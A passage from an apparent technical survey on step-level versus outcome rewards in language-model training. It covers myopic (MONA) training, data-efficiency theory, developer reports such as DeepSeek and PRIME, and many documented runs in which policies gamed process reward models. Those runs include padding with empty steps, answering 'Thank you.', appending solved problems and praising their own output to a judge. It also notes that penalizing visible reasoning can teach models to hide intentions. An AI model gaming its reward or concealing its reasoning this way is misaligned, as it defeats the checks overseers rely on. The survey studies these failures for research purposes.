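Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole episode, which Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia. Training reinforces each step using the rewards in a window of M steps, starting with the current one, plus a single approval that stands in for everything after the window. In MONA, M = 1, and in ordinary training the window covers the whole episode. Rewards after the window don't count directly, whereas a discount factor makes later rewards count gradually less.

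Rewards outside a step's window can still affect that step indirectly. When M is greater than 1, the windows overlap, so a reward outside the first step's window may fall inside the second's. That reward shapes what the model learns to do at the second step, and this changes which first step earns the most reward.

Suppose the testing task has a third step, at which the model earns a bonus of 0.5 if it wrote the program quickly. A careful program would pass 95% of the thorough tests and a hurried one 60%, and either would pass all the easy ones. Let M be 2, and ignore the approval at the end of each window. Without the bonus, the model writes careful programs, and training favors thorough tests because they bring 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85 over the first two steps, compared with 1.8 for easy tests. With the bonus, the model learns to hurry at the second step, because 0.6 + 0.5 is more than 0.95. Thorough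 tests then bring only 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 over the first two steps, so the bonus makes training favor easy tests even though it falls outside the first step's window.

Farquhar and colleagues describe this coupling as hard to predict but probably more benign than training on the full return. At the first step, the model still has no incentive to secure the bonus and only adapts to what it will do at later steps.

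*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) instead defines the objective as a discounted sum of approvals over the next h steps. With h = 1, the objective for each action again depends only on that action's approval. With a larger h, it also includes later approvals, which brings back the incentive to steer toward situations that the overseer rates highly.

A longer window usually means more capable behavior and more room for multi-step hacks, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which a one-step model earns 91 points, the maximum, while a two-step model earns −91 because it takes a path that looks better over two steps and then ends badly. A short-horizon model may also stumble on a long hack if the preparation happens to score well by itself, and then exploit the result once it is within reach. They therefore prove only that one-step training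 removes the incentive to plan multi-step hacks, not that it rules them out. They consider it much less dangerous for a model to stumble on a hack than to search for one.

The horizon is counted in steps, so its meaning depends on how much a step contains. If developers score the tests and the program together as one step, easy tests earn 1.8 within that step, and one-step training favors them. Farquhar and colleagues, much like Lindner, advise making a step safely smaller than one in which the model could do unacceptable harm. They add that it should be no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The limit on harm might allow a long step for a weak model, but they expect it to be strict and hard to determine for a model far more capable than people.

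A shorter horizon doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the paper's programming task, the model can write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. This hack takes one step, so it earns the same reward at any horizon.

### How much data each kind of score requires

Theorists have also studied whether models learn more efficiently from step scores than from outcomes. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from recorded runs that include the true reward for every step with learning from runs that include only the sum of those rewards. They prove that the sums are enough to learn a good policy, and that the extra data needed grows only polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of steps.

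Their method estimates a reward for every step, choosing the estimates so that they add up as closely as possible to the recorded totals. Developers can then give these estimates to any algorithm that needs step rewards. For a policy π, the gap between its estimated average return and its true one is, up to a constant factor, at most

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of recorded runs, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the policy's behavior. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data contain that action in that situation.

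Surprisingly, totals are enough even though errors in the step estimates can cancel. If the method overrates an early step by 0.2 and underrates a later one by 0.2, the total still looks right. But if many runs pass through the same situation, the data combine different beginnings with different endings. Errors that cancel in one combination will show up in another, unless the error in the beginning is nearly the same for every beginning and the error in the ending is nearly the same for every ending. In that case the errors cancel everywhere and don't affect which policy looks best.

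The argument depends on different runs reaching the same situations. Suppose the data come from choosing at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, and the policy always takes the first action. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 2. If every sequence of choices leads to a different situation, C at the last step is 2²⁰, or about a million. Language models are closer to the second case, because the situation is the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when a model generates text token by token, covering every situation essentially means covering every complete run.

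*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that for summed rewards, learning from outcome labels adds one factor of H to the number of runs needed, so a ten-step task needs roughly ten times as many. The increase is far larger when the outcome isn't a sum. If a run scores 1 only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H runs even with good coverage, because almost all the recorded runs score 0 and give almost no information about which step failed. Many mathematical proofs resemble this case, since one false step can invalidate the whole argument.

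A similar result holds when the model gathers its own data during training. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find that outcomes are almost as informative as step rewards if a suitable fixed dataset could cover everything the policies might do. But they also construct two-step problems where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function, while learning from step rewards remains easy. In a simplified model of long chains of skills, *h1* (2025) shows that training directly on final outcomes needs batches that grow exponentially with the length of the chain, because so few attempts succeed. Rewarding each step avoids this, as does starting with short chains and gradually lengthening them.

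These are good reasons to use step scores, but they concern how efficiently a model learns. All these comparisons assume that the reward is correct. In the setup of Jia and colleagues, the step rewards and the totals come from the same true reward function, so there is no overseer to mislead and no gap between what the developers want and what they measure. The horizon also stays the same, because the goal in both cases is the highest total return. The theorem therefore compares frequent scores with a single final score, and doesn't address what happens when training stops passing later scores back to earlier steps.

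Jia and colleagues' second main result makes this easier to see. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a process reward. This function measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation, counting everything that happens afterwards. A model that maximizes the sum of the advantages over an episode also maximizes the original return, because the sum and the return differ only by a constant.

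The same isn't true of the policy's Q-function, the expected return after each action, which developers often use to produce step scores. Suppose action a earns 1 now and nothing later, and action b earns nothing now and 0.7 later. The Q-values of the first step are 1 for a and 0.7 for b, which is the right order. But if training adds the Q-value of the second step, a still has 1 while b has 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, so training favors b because its later reward is counted twice. Ngo's conversion avoids this by subtracting the next step's best approval, and one-step training does so by never adding the scores together.

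An advantage function preserves the goal exactly, including any flaw in it. In the earlier two-step example, a policy that writes easy and thorough tests equally often has an average return of 1.65, so easy tests have an advantage of +0.15 and thorough tests −0.15. A process reward model trained on these numbers would rate writing easy tests as a good step, and more data would only reinforce that rating. One-step training on its scores would also favor easy tests, because the advantage already includes the program's inflated score.

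## What developers of reasoning models have reported

The best-known report of a developer giving up on step rewards comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project and dropped them, partly because of reward hacking. It published too little about those attempts to show whether the problems came from scoring steps or from a long horizon.

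### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, which it trained almost entirely on final results. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that software checked the model's math answers against an answer key and ran its programs against tests. The only other reward was for using the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, although no reward depended on whether its reasoning was sound.

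The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each question. It scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all use the right format, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training applies an answer's score to every line in it, so a false line in a correct answer gets the same +1.7 as the sound lines.

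DeepSeek's account of step rewards is one paragraph under the heading "Unsuccessful Attempts". It appears in the supplement to the version published in *Nature* in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The paragraph gives three reasons for dropping process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from a model may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
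- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the whole process.

The first two problems are worse for models that correct themselves. By the end of training, R1-Zero used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as at the start. In the pencil problem, such a model might write "36 × 0.50 = 16", then "Wait, that's 18", and finish correctly. Under the rule Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators, every step from the first major mistake onward counts as incorrect, including the correction. DeepSeek describes a related problem with models that predict the final reward from a partial answer, since the rest of the answer may contradict what came before. These problems make step scores less accurate whether the horizon is long or short.

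DeepSeek gives little data to support its claim about hacking. It cites a 2022 paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which studied reward models that score whole responses. The company says it saw learned reward models being hacked in large-scale training, but it shows no training curve or example for a PRM. The supplement's graph of reward hacking concerns a reward model that scored the helpfulness of responses. As training continued, the helpfulness score rose while performance on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces fell. That reward model scored only the final summary that the user reads, so the graph shows a failure of outcome supervision. Better evidence about PRMs comes from other work, including 2024 training runs by Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues in which models learned to game step scores.

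DeepSeek also gives no formula or discount factor for combining a solution's step scores in these attempts, and doesn't say whether a high score for a late step also reinforced earlier ones. Its report therefore doesn't establish whether the horizon was ever shortened. If training added up the scores, the model could have gained by steering toward steps that the PRM overrated, a problem that the 2025 paper on the PURE training method attributes to summing scores. If each score reinforced only its own step, any hacking would have been the single-step kind, which the MONA paper predicts will remain.

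The company found process reward models (PRMs) good at picking the best of several answers and at guiding a search, but judged their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the computation they required. It added that its failures don't mean the approach can't produce good reasoning models.

R1-Zero's success is also limited to tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek acknowledges that its reliable checks don't extend well to open-ended work such as long-form writing. For general requests it used learned reward models. These were prone to reward hacking, so DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage. Ought's argument for judging steps was mainly about tasks whose outcomes arrive too late or can't be measured, and R1-Zero provides no evidence about those tasks.

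### PRIME and the cost of keeping a PRM up to date

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, accept much of DeepSeek's diagnosis but propose a remedy. They observe that the leading models rely mainly on checkable outcomes and haven't shown meaningful progress with step rewards. They attribute this largely to the work needed to update a PRM while the policy trains. A fixed PRM becomes unreliable as the policy starts writing solutions unlike those the PRM learned from. Updating it normally requires new step labels, from people or from sampled continuations. The sampling method takes about ten times as many samples as generating whole answers alone.

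Their method, PRIME, needs only the outcome of each answer. It starts with two identical copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed. The other learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Each step is a single token, which is a word or part of a word, and its score is

r(yₜ) = β · log [ π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) ]

where π(yₜ) is the probability that the trained copy gives to token yₜ after the text so far, π_ref(yₜ) is the reference copy's probability for the same token, and β is a constant, set to 0.05. If the trained copy considers a token twice as likely as the reference does, the token scores about +0.035. If it considers the token half as likely, the score is −0.035. Training pushes the total over all tokens up for correct answers and down for incorrect ones. The token scores are therefore a by-product of learning to predict outcomes, and nobody ever judges a step.

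PRIME also keeps a long horizon. It decides how strongly to reinforce a token by adding up the scores of that token and all later ones, after subtracting an average, and adding a reward for the final answer. With a discount factor of 1, and ignoring the average, the token scores add up to the PRM's rating of the finished answer minus its rating of the text before the token. So even the part of the reward that comes from step scores depends on how the whole answer turned out.

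Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with the same training on outcomes alone, using a model with 7 billion parameters. After 240 training steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, and outcome-only training averaged 36.9%. PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. Each step took 680 seconds rather than 531, but PRIME still reached that reward about twice as fast.

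In a comparison relevant to DeepSeek's complaint about retraining, Cui and colleagues trained a PRM in advance on 500,000 extra examples, then used it in two runs, frozen in one and continually updated in the other. The frozen PRM was highly accurate at first in telling the policy's correct answers from its incorrect ones, but its accuracy fell steadily. The updated PRM became more accurate, and the policy trained with it did better on the benchmarks. An updated PRM that started as an ordinary language model, with no advance training, did best. Cui and colleagues suspect that this is because it learned only from the policy's own answers.

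Cui and colleagues interpret the frozen PRM's decline as over-optimization, a form of reward hacking. The decline is good evidence that a fixed PRM becomes less accurate during training, but it doesn't identify a specific exploit that the policy learned. A PRM can also lose accuracy because the policy's new answers differ from those the PRM was trained on. Since both runs counted later scores in full, the experiment shows that updating the PRM helps under a long horizon, but it didn't test whether a shorter horizon would also have helped.

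### Step rewards in use since late 2025

Some developers now report using step rewards in full-scale training. MiniMax's *Forge*, posted on February 13, 2026, describes how the Chinese company trained its model M2.5 to carry out long tasks with software tools. One result may depend on thousands of actions in a text of up to 200,000 tokens, which makes it very hard to work out which actions deserve credit. MiniMax therefore adds rewards and penalties for particular behaviors along the way, such as a penalty for mixing languages or calling a tool incorrectly. It also rewards the model for finishing quickly.

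These rewards avoid some of the difficulties that DeepSeek described, because checking whether a tool call is valid is much easier than judging whether a line of reasoning is good. They are also very different from the approval that Christiano and the MONA researchers have in mind. MiniMax didn't shorten the horizon either. It trains on the return, which it calls "reward-to-go", so later rewards can still outweigh the penalty for a tool call. MiniMax reports that its rewards improve credit assignment and stabilize training, but gives no results from a run without the step rewards.

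Other developers still avoid learned reward models altogether. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (May 2026) describes how the software company JetBrains trained its language model Mellum 2 with reinforcement learning based only on automatic checks of correctness. The developers chose only tasks that had such a check, so that they would not need a separate reward model whose errors might drown out the useful signal. DeepSeek had a similar worry, but JetBrains reports no attempt to train with step scores.

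Another kind of step reward has spread through on-policy distillation, in which a smaller student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Thinking Machines Lab's post *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares this scoring to process reward modeling and calls the method cheap and powerful. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the lab reproduced the method used for Alibaba's Qwen3 models with a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning needs. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) derives on-policy distillation as a special case of reinforcement learning with a reward for every token and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which makes the connection to step rewards exact.

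In the pencil problem, a student that wrote "36 × 0.50 = 16" would immediately get a low score for "16", even if a later error canceled it out. Developers can reinforce each token by its own score alone, so the method is compatible with one-step training. But the score measures how closely the student matches the teacher, not how useful a step seems, which makes the method closer to the copying that Hubinger raised as an exception to Ngo's argument. The method also needs a teacher that can already do the task well, so its success doesn't show whether approval works when the overseer is weaker than the model.

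### Grading the visible reasoning

A developer can also grade a model's reasoning without scoring its steps. DeepSeek did this in training R1, although it had rejected process reward models. R1-Zero often switched between languages while reasoning, so for R1 DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but made programming performance slightly worse. DeepSeek's safety reward model also evaluated the reasoning along with the answer. In both cases, DeepSeek scored the reasoning as a whole and added that score to the reward for the full response.

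Some developers try to keep reasoning out of the reward entirely, because they want to read it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI found that penalizing bad intentions in a model's visible reasoning can teach the model to hide them. In March 2025 it recommended against strong training pressure on that reasoning, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

Keeping reasoning out of the reward has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several incidents that Anthropic disclosed. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while Claude Mythos was being trained. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller amount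 of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of its training. A developer's description of its own rewards can therefore be wrong even when the developer is being honest. The incidents are not examples of process supervision, though, because a reward function with access to the reasoning need not score each step.

### Missing comparisons and selective disclosure

Developers have reason to publish some results and not others. A company that made step rewards work well might keep the method secret, while one that abandoned them loses little by admitting it. Researchers who propose a new method, like the team behind PRIME, instead tend to publish when it succeeds. DeepSeek disclosed more than most by submitting its work to outside reviewers, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls a rarity for an AI company. Even so, it devoted only one sentence to the hacking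 of PRMs, without saying how many runs it tried, how large the models were, how it trained the PRMs or what the hacking looked like.

Of these developers, only Cui and colleagues compared similar runs with and without step scores, and they kept the horizon long throughout. None of the developers reports training the same model against the same PRM twice, once counting later scores and once not. That comparison would be needed to find out whether a shorter horizon would have prevented the hacking that DeepSeek describes.

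## Training runs in which models learned to game step scores

Other researchers have described the hacking of process reward models (PRMs) in far more detail than DeepSeek did, though in smaller models. They published the reward formulas, the accuracy figures and the text that the models wrote as training went wrong. The recurring faults are that PRMs give high scores to steps that contribute nothing, and that many training setups add the scores up, which rewards a model for writing more of those steps. A bad scorer can ruin a run by itself, but summing the scores causes the damage much sooner. None of the mathematical runs compared a long horizon with one-step training.

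### Empty steps that paid better than a correct answer

Gao, Xu and colleagues diagnosed the problem early and in detail in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), three months before DeepSeek released R1. They tested whether a PRM could improve on training that only checks final answers. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured how many MATH test problems it solved when it always chose its most likely next token.

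| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer plus an outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Correct answer plus step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16% |
| Correct answer plus normalized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66% |
| Correct answer plus normalized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36% |

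After training with step scores, the model was less than half as accurate as it had been before any training, even though it was rewarded for correct answers throughout. A correct answer earned 5 points, and the process reward model could add at most 1 point per step. But training summed the step scores over the whole solution, so six empty steps scoring 0.9 each earned more than a correct answer.

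Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, …, the trained model began with the steps "Understand pattern" (which scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96). Its later steps were just single words and an emoji. The return was 146.42, so the model must have written at least 142 steps, even if it was also rewarded for a right answer.

The PRM was plainly wrong about the opening steps, giving near-perfect scores to headings with no mathematics. It scored the later steps more sensibly, giving 0.20 to the emoji and 0.13 to a step that read "nothing". But no score was below zero, so even a step the PRM rated as almost certainly bad added to the total.

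To confirm that padding raised the return, Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions by hand. In one version they added nonsense such as "Step done" to the end, and in another they repeated a step from the middle. Both versions received much higher returns than the originals. The fault was therefore in the reward before any model had trained on it. Subtracting a constant penalty for every step didn't fix it.

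Normalizing the step scores, as DeepSeek had done for an earlier mathematics model, only delayed the collapse. After two epochs, the model trained this way was nearly as accurate as the one trained on answers alone, but its accuracy began to fall sharply in the third. A team that stopped after two epochs could have concluded that step scores were harmless.

The PRM's training data probably contributed to its mistakes. Gao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution eight times and labeled the latest step correct if any attempt reached the right answer. An empty step rarely prevents a stronger model from finishing the problem, so these labels carry little information about whether a step helped.

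This run therefore had both faults. The PRM overrated empty steps, and because the scores were summed, even low-scoring steps added to the total reward. With one-step training, the points for later padding could not have reinforced the steps before it. But such training might still have favored "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, over a calculation that could turn out wrong. Gao and colleagues prevented the collapse with two changes to the reward formula, called Clip and Delta, and did not try one-step training.

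### PRMs that fail without a sum

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026) tested three openly available PRMs in a setting where padding could not raise a solution's overall score. Two were versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimates at each step how likely the solution is to succeed. The third was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first wrong step. The overall score was the last step's score for the Skywork models and the lowest step score for the Qwen model.

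The tests had three tiers of increasing pressure. In the mildest, Tiwari and colleagues edited existing solutions and recorded how the scores of the two larger PRMs changed. Edits that altered only the wording, length or order of a step barely moved the average score (by 0.04 or less). Edits that broke the link between question and reasoning should have cut the scores sharply, but often didn't.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
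|---|---|---|
| New numbers in the question, old solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Solution paired with an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Not every small score change in the table is a mistake by the PRM. One added assumption was that two numbers are both greater than 20, and a solution can remain sound if no later step depends on such a claim. The paper's text also describes Skywork as reliably catching unrelated questions and Qwen as mostly missing them, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen. Still, a PRM that gives a high score to the solution to a different problem can't be checking whether the reasoning answers the question.

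For the middle tier, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. They then tested the strings on eight solutions not used in the search. The small Skywork model's average score rose from 0.305 to 0.924, although the added text did not improve the reasoning. The other two PRMs' averages rose much less. The larger Skywork model's rose from 0.320 to 0.389 at most, and the Qwen model's from 0.287 to 0.309. Changes that small mean little with only eight solutions, so in this tier Tiwari and colleagues found a serious weakness in one of the three PRMs.

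In the last tier, Tiwari and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from the 2024 AIME with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, and with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the policy learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Its score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to zero.

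That sentence contains no error, so a PRM built to find errors has nothing to mark down. The hack is also only one step long, so its lowest score, last score and summed score are all the same number, and one-step training on this PRM would have rewarded it just as highly. The Qwen model had been the hardest to fool in the search for misleading text, but it failed completely once a policy could choose what to write.

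The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of their score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the policy before training. On this measure, 43% of the gain came from phrasing. The rest can't reflect much real improvement, because the policy still solved almost none of its training problems. Rewording had barely affected the larger Skywork model's scores for ordinary solutions, so the policy seems to have learned phrasing that such solutions seldom contain.

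These runs show that misjudged steps are enough to ruin training, even when step scores aren't summed. The runs are also a harsh test, because AIME problems are so hard for a model of this size that it had few ways to raise its score without gaming it, and there was no reward for correct answers to discourage gaming.

### How the trick depends on the formula

Two projects with somewhat larger models found that some of the gaming comes from how training combines the step scores. In *Stop Summation*, which introduced the PURE method, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained policies with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They trained their PRM on the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected, so automatic labels can't explain its failures. The PRM was also good by the standards of the time, scoring slightly above the best previous result they cite on ProcessBench, which tests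 how well a model finds the first error in a solution.

When Cheng and colleagues summed the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25. It collapsed at the same point when they also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems. By training step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Counting only each solution's lowest step score delayed the hacking until training step 270.

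*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using 14-billion-parameter PRMs that judge each step in words and then give a verdict on the whole solution. The paper tested several ways of turning these judgments into a reward, and the policy learned a different way to game each one.

| What the policy learned to do | Reward | Why it paid |
|---|---|---|
| Write plans and never calculate (Cheng and colleagues) | Sum of step scores | Plans scored well and added up, while calculations could lose points |
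| Write the solution as one huge step (Cheng and colleagues) | Step scores minus an average per step | The subtraction cost more for solutions with more steps |
| Reply "Thank you." or nothing at all (Cheng and colleagues) | Lowest step score | The PRM gave a high score to a harmless remark |
| Split simple arithmetic into many steps (Rahman and colleagues) | Partly the share of steps judged correct | Easy extra steps diluted the errors |
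| Put everything into one step (Rahman and colleagues) | Each step score divided by the number of steps | A single approved step kept its full score |
| Add an unrelated, solved problem at the end (Rahman and colleagues) | Verdict on the whole response | The PRM judged the added problem instead |

The plans without calculations are the clearest case of damage from summing step scores. When asked to evaluate a sum of three trigonometric terms, one policy wrote seven numbered steps about which identities to use. The last step explained that adding the results would give the final value, but the policy never worked it out. Each step is defensible as part of a solution, but the solution as a whole is useless. In another example, the PRM correctly gave negative scores to false calculations. The policy could avoid these penalties by never calculating, and training on the sum made the planning steps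 more likely and the calculations less likely.

Rewarding "Thank you." as a complete answer is a failure of the scorer. The PRM scores steps from left to right, using only the text so far. "Thank you." contains no error, and the score can't account for whether anything follows. Cheng and colleagues consider this kind of hacking inevitable when a PRM of this design is the only source of reward.

Splitting arithmetic into more steps raised the policy's reward because Rahman and colleagues based 40% of the reward on the share of correct steps. A problem that took the policy 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later. One error in 19 steps leaves 94.7% of them correct, but one error in 39 leaves 97.4%, so the same mistake lowers this part of the reward by about half as much. Dividing each score by the number of steps led the policy to combine steps instead. In both cases the policy changed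 how it divided its work, which didn't require better reasoning.

The most damaging trick was adding a solved problem. Policies trained with PRMs reached a perfect reward within 50 to 100 training steps, while their accuracy on real test problems fell to nearly zero. The same trick worked on a model that judged only the final answer, but later, after about 400 steps. The weakness is therefore common to learned judges, and switching from step scores to outcome scores didn't remove it.

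This exploit was also easy to block. Rahman and colleagues gave no reward to any response that contained more than one final answer or any text after the answer. With that rule, their best PRM trained the policy to an average of 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers. The reward used only the PRM's final verdict, although the PRM had examined every step. A version that used the step judgments to decide which steps to reinforce scored 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the verdict-only version. Without a penalty for extra steps, it also led the policy to split its work. PRMs can evidently be useful in training, at least when developers find and close the loopholes.

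Models can game answer checking too. One of Cheng and colleagues' runs combined correctness rewards with step scores at double weight, and the policy began producing very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The checker passed them, the PRM didn't penalize the repetition, and training collapsed within five steps. When the researchers stopped rewarding answers that a repetition detector flagged, the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

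### Tool-using agents and larger models

The policies in all these mathematical runs had 7 billion parameters or fewer. A more capable policy might solve more problems honestly and have less to gain from empty steps, or it might find tricks much harder to notice than an emoji. The scorers were also small and stayed fixed while the policies trained, so a policy could keep exploiting the same weakness. No person judged the steps during training, and a person would surely have rejected "Thank you." as a solution.

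These runs used math problems, which don't pose the danger that MONA addresses. A line of algebra can't change the tests that later steps must pass or affect the world in ways an overseer might miss. The tricks in these runs were crude and visible to anyone who read the output. The runs show how quickly a policy finds errors in a scorer, but not whether step scores would catch a model that prepares a deception over many reasonable-looking actions.

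In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make slide presentations with 14 software tools. The reward for each action was the resulting change in the presentation's quality, plus 0.01 if the tool ran successfully or minus 0.02 if it failed. After 200 training steps, the model finished 46 of 48 presentations, with an average quality of 0.724 out of 1. After 1,000 steps, it made no slides and used all 35 of its turns to call a tool that reviews the presentation without changing it.

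The review tool always reported success, so the 35 calls earned 0.35 points. The total reward doesn't explain why the model settled into this loop, because a good presentation would have earned about twice as much from its gains in quality alone. But the calls were safe, whereas tools that built slides could fail and lose points. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam also blame their training setup, which compared only two attempts at a time and had no penalty for drifting away from the original model. The average training reward rose from about −0.95 to −0.1, so the reward curve looked like progress. The step reward was a simple rule and not a PRM, but it had the familiar flaw of rewarding an action that did nothing.

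A model trained to write critiques also learned to raise its reward through repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a process reward for how closely the model's critiques matched those of human reviewers. When the reward counted only how many of the reviewers' points were covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that balanced coverage against precision worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

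*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that gamed its reward within a single turn. The model was trained to predict how an agent's environment would respond to an action, and a judge model scored its predictions. It learned to insert praise for its own output, such as a remark that an operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly. It also echoed key terms from the judge's instructions. Each training example covered one prediction, with no reward from later turns, so a shorter horizon could not have removed the incentive. The developers responded by basing part of the reward on automatic checks that praise can't influence.

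Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained the largest models in this group, agents with 9 and 27 billion parameters that write software and use a computer's command line (*Lean4AgenticRL*). They divide a task into stages and reward the agent for meeting each stage's goals, some of which a language model judges. They warn that an agent could learn to imitate the required work without doing it. For example, if a stage calls for repeated attempts at a repair, the agent could mislead the judge by running the same test several times.

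As a safeguard, their automatic checks for repeated or pointless commands can only take points away, so an agent can't earn anything by satisfying them. The stage reward never counts for more than half as much as the final result, and it applies only when none of the attempts at a task succeed or at least three quarters of them do. Each action receives the score for its own stage but not for later ones, and the final result still affects every action. The larger agent reached 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a test of command-line tasks, which shows that step rewards can be part of successful training at that size. But Wang and colleagues warn only that a model may learn to repeat tests. They don't report this as the outcome of a particular run, so we can't tell from their warning how often larger agents game their step scores.

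## Experiments that change how step scores are added up

If models pad their solutions because training sums the step scores, combining the scores differently should stop the padding. Several teams have tried this, and their new formulas stabilized training runs that had quickly collapsed. But a new formula doesn't change the score that the process reward model (PRM) gives each step, so a model can still increase its reward by writing steps that the PRM overrates. Most of the successful runs also checked final answers, and in the one project that separated the two effects, the checking mattered more than the formula.

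### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues, whose model had learned to write one-word steps and an emoji, tried two repairs. Let pₖ be the PRM's score for step k, between 0 and 1, in a solution with n steps. The first repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything positive to zero:

rₖ = min(pₖ − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step that scores below it loses points, so an extra step can never raise the total.

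The second repair, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

rₖ = pₖ − pₖ₊₁ for k < n − 1

rₙ₋₁ = pₙ₋₁

rₙ = 0

The last step gets no step score because a separate reward, C, already depends on the final answer. C is 5 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To find the return from step k, add up the rewards from there to the end:

(pₖ − pₖ₊₁) + (pₖ₊₁ − pₖ₊₂) + … + (pₙ₋₂ − pₙ₋₁) + pₙ₋₁ + C = pₖ + C

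Every score after pₖ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel. This leaves the step's own score plus the reward for correctness.

Gao and colleagues designed Delta to keep the total bounded, but it also shortens the horizon of the step scores to a single step. The correctness reward C keeps the full horizon, since it reinforces every step from the first to the last. Delta therefore combines one-step training with outcome supervision, and it would not stop a multi-step hack that improves the measured outcome. In the earlier testing example, with the program's test score as the final reward, easy tests would still get the higher total, 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 versus 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5.

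Delta looks like potential-based shaping, a standard technique, but with the subtraction reversed. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ(s) rates how promising a situation is and s′ is the next situation. The intermediate Φ terms also cancel when the rewards are added up, so shaping can't change which policy is best if every finished solution has the same Φ. Delta leaves pₖ in the return, so it changes which steps training favors. This helps when the PRM scores a step correctly and does harm when it doesn't.

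### What padding earns under each formula

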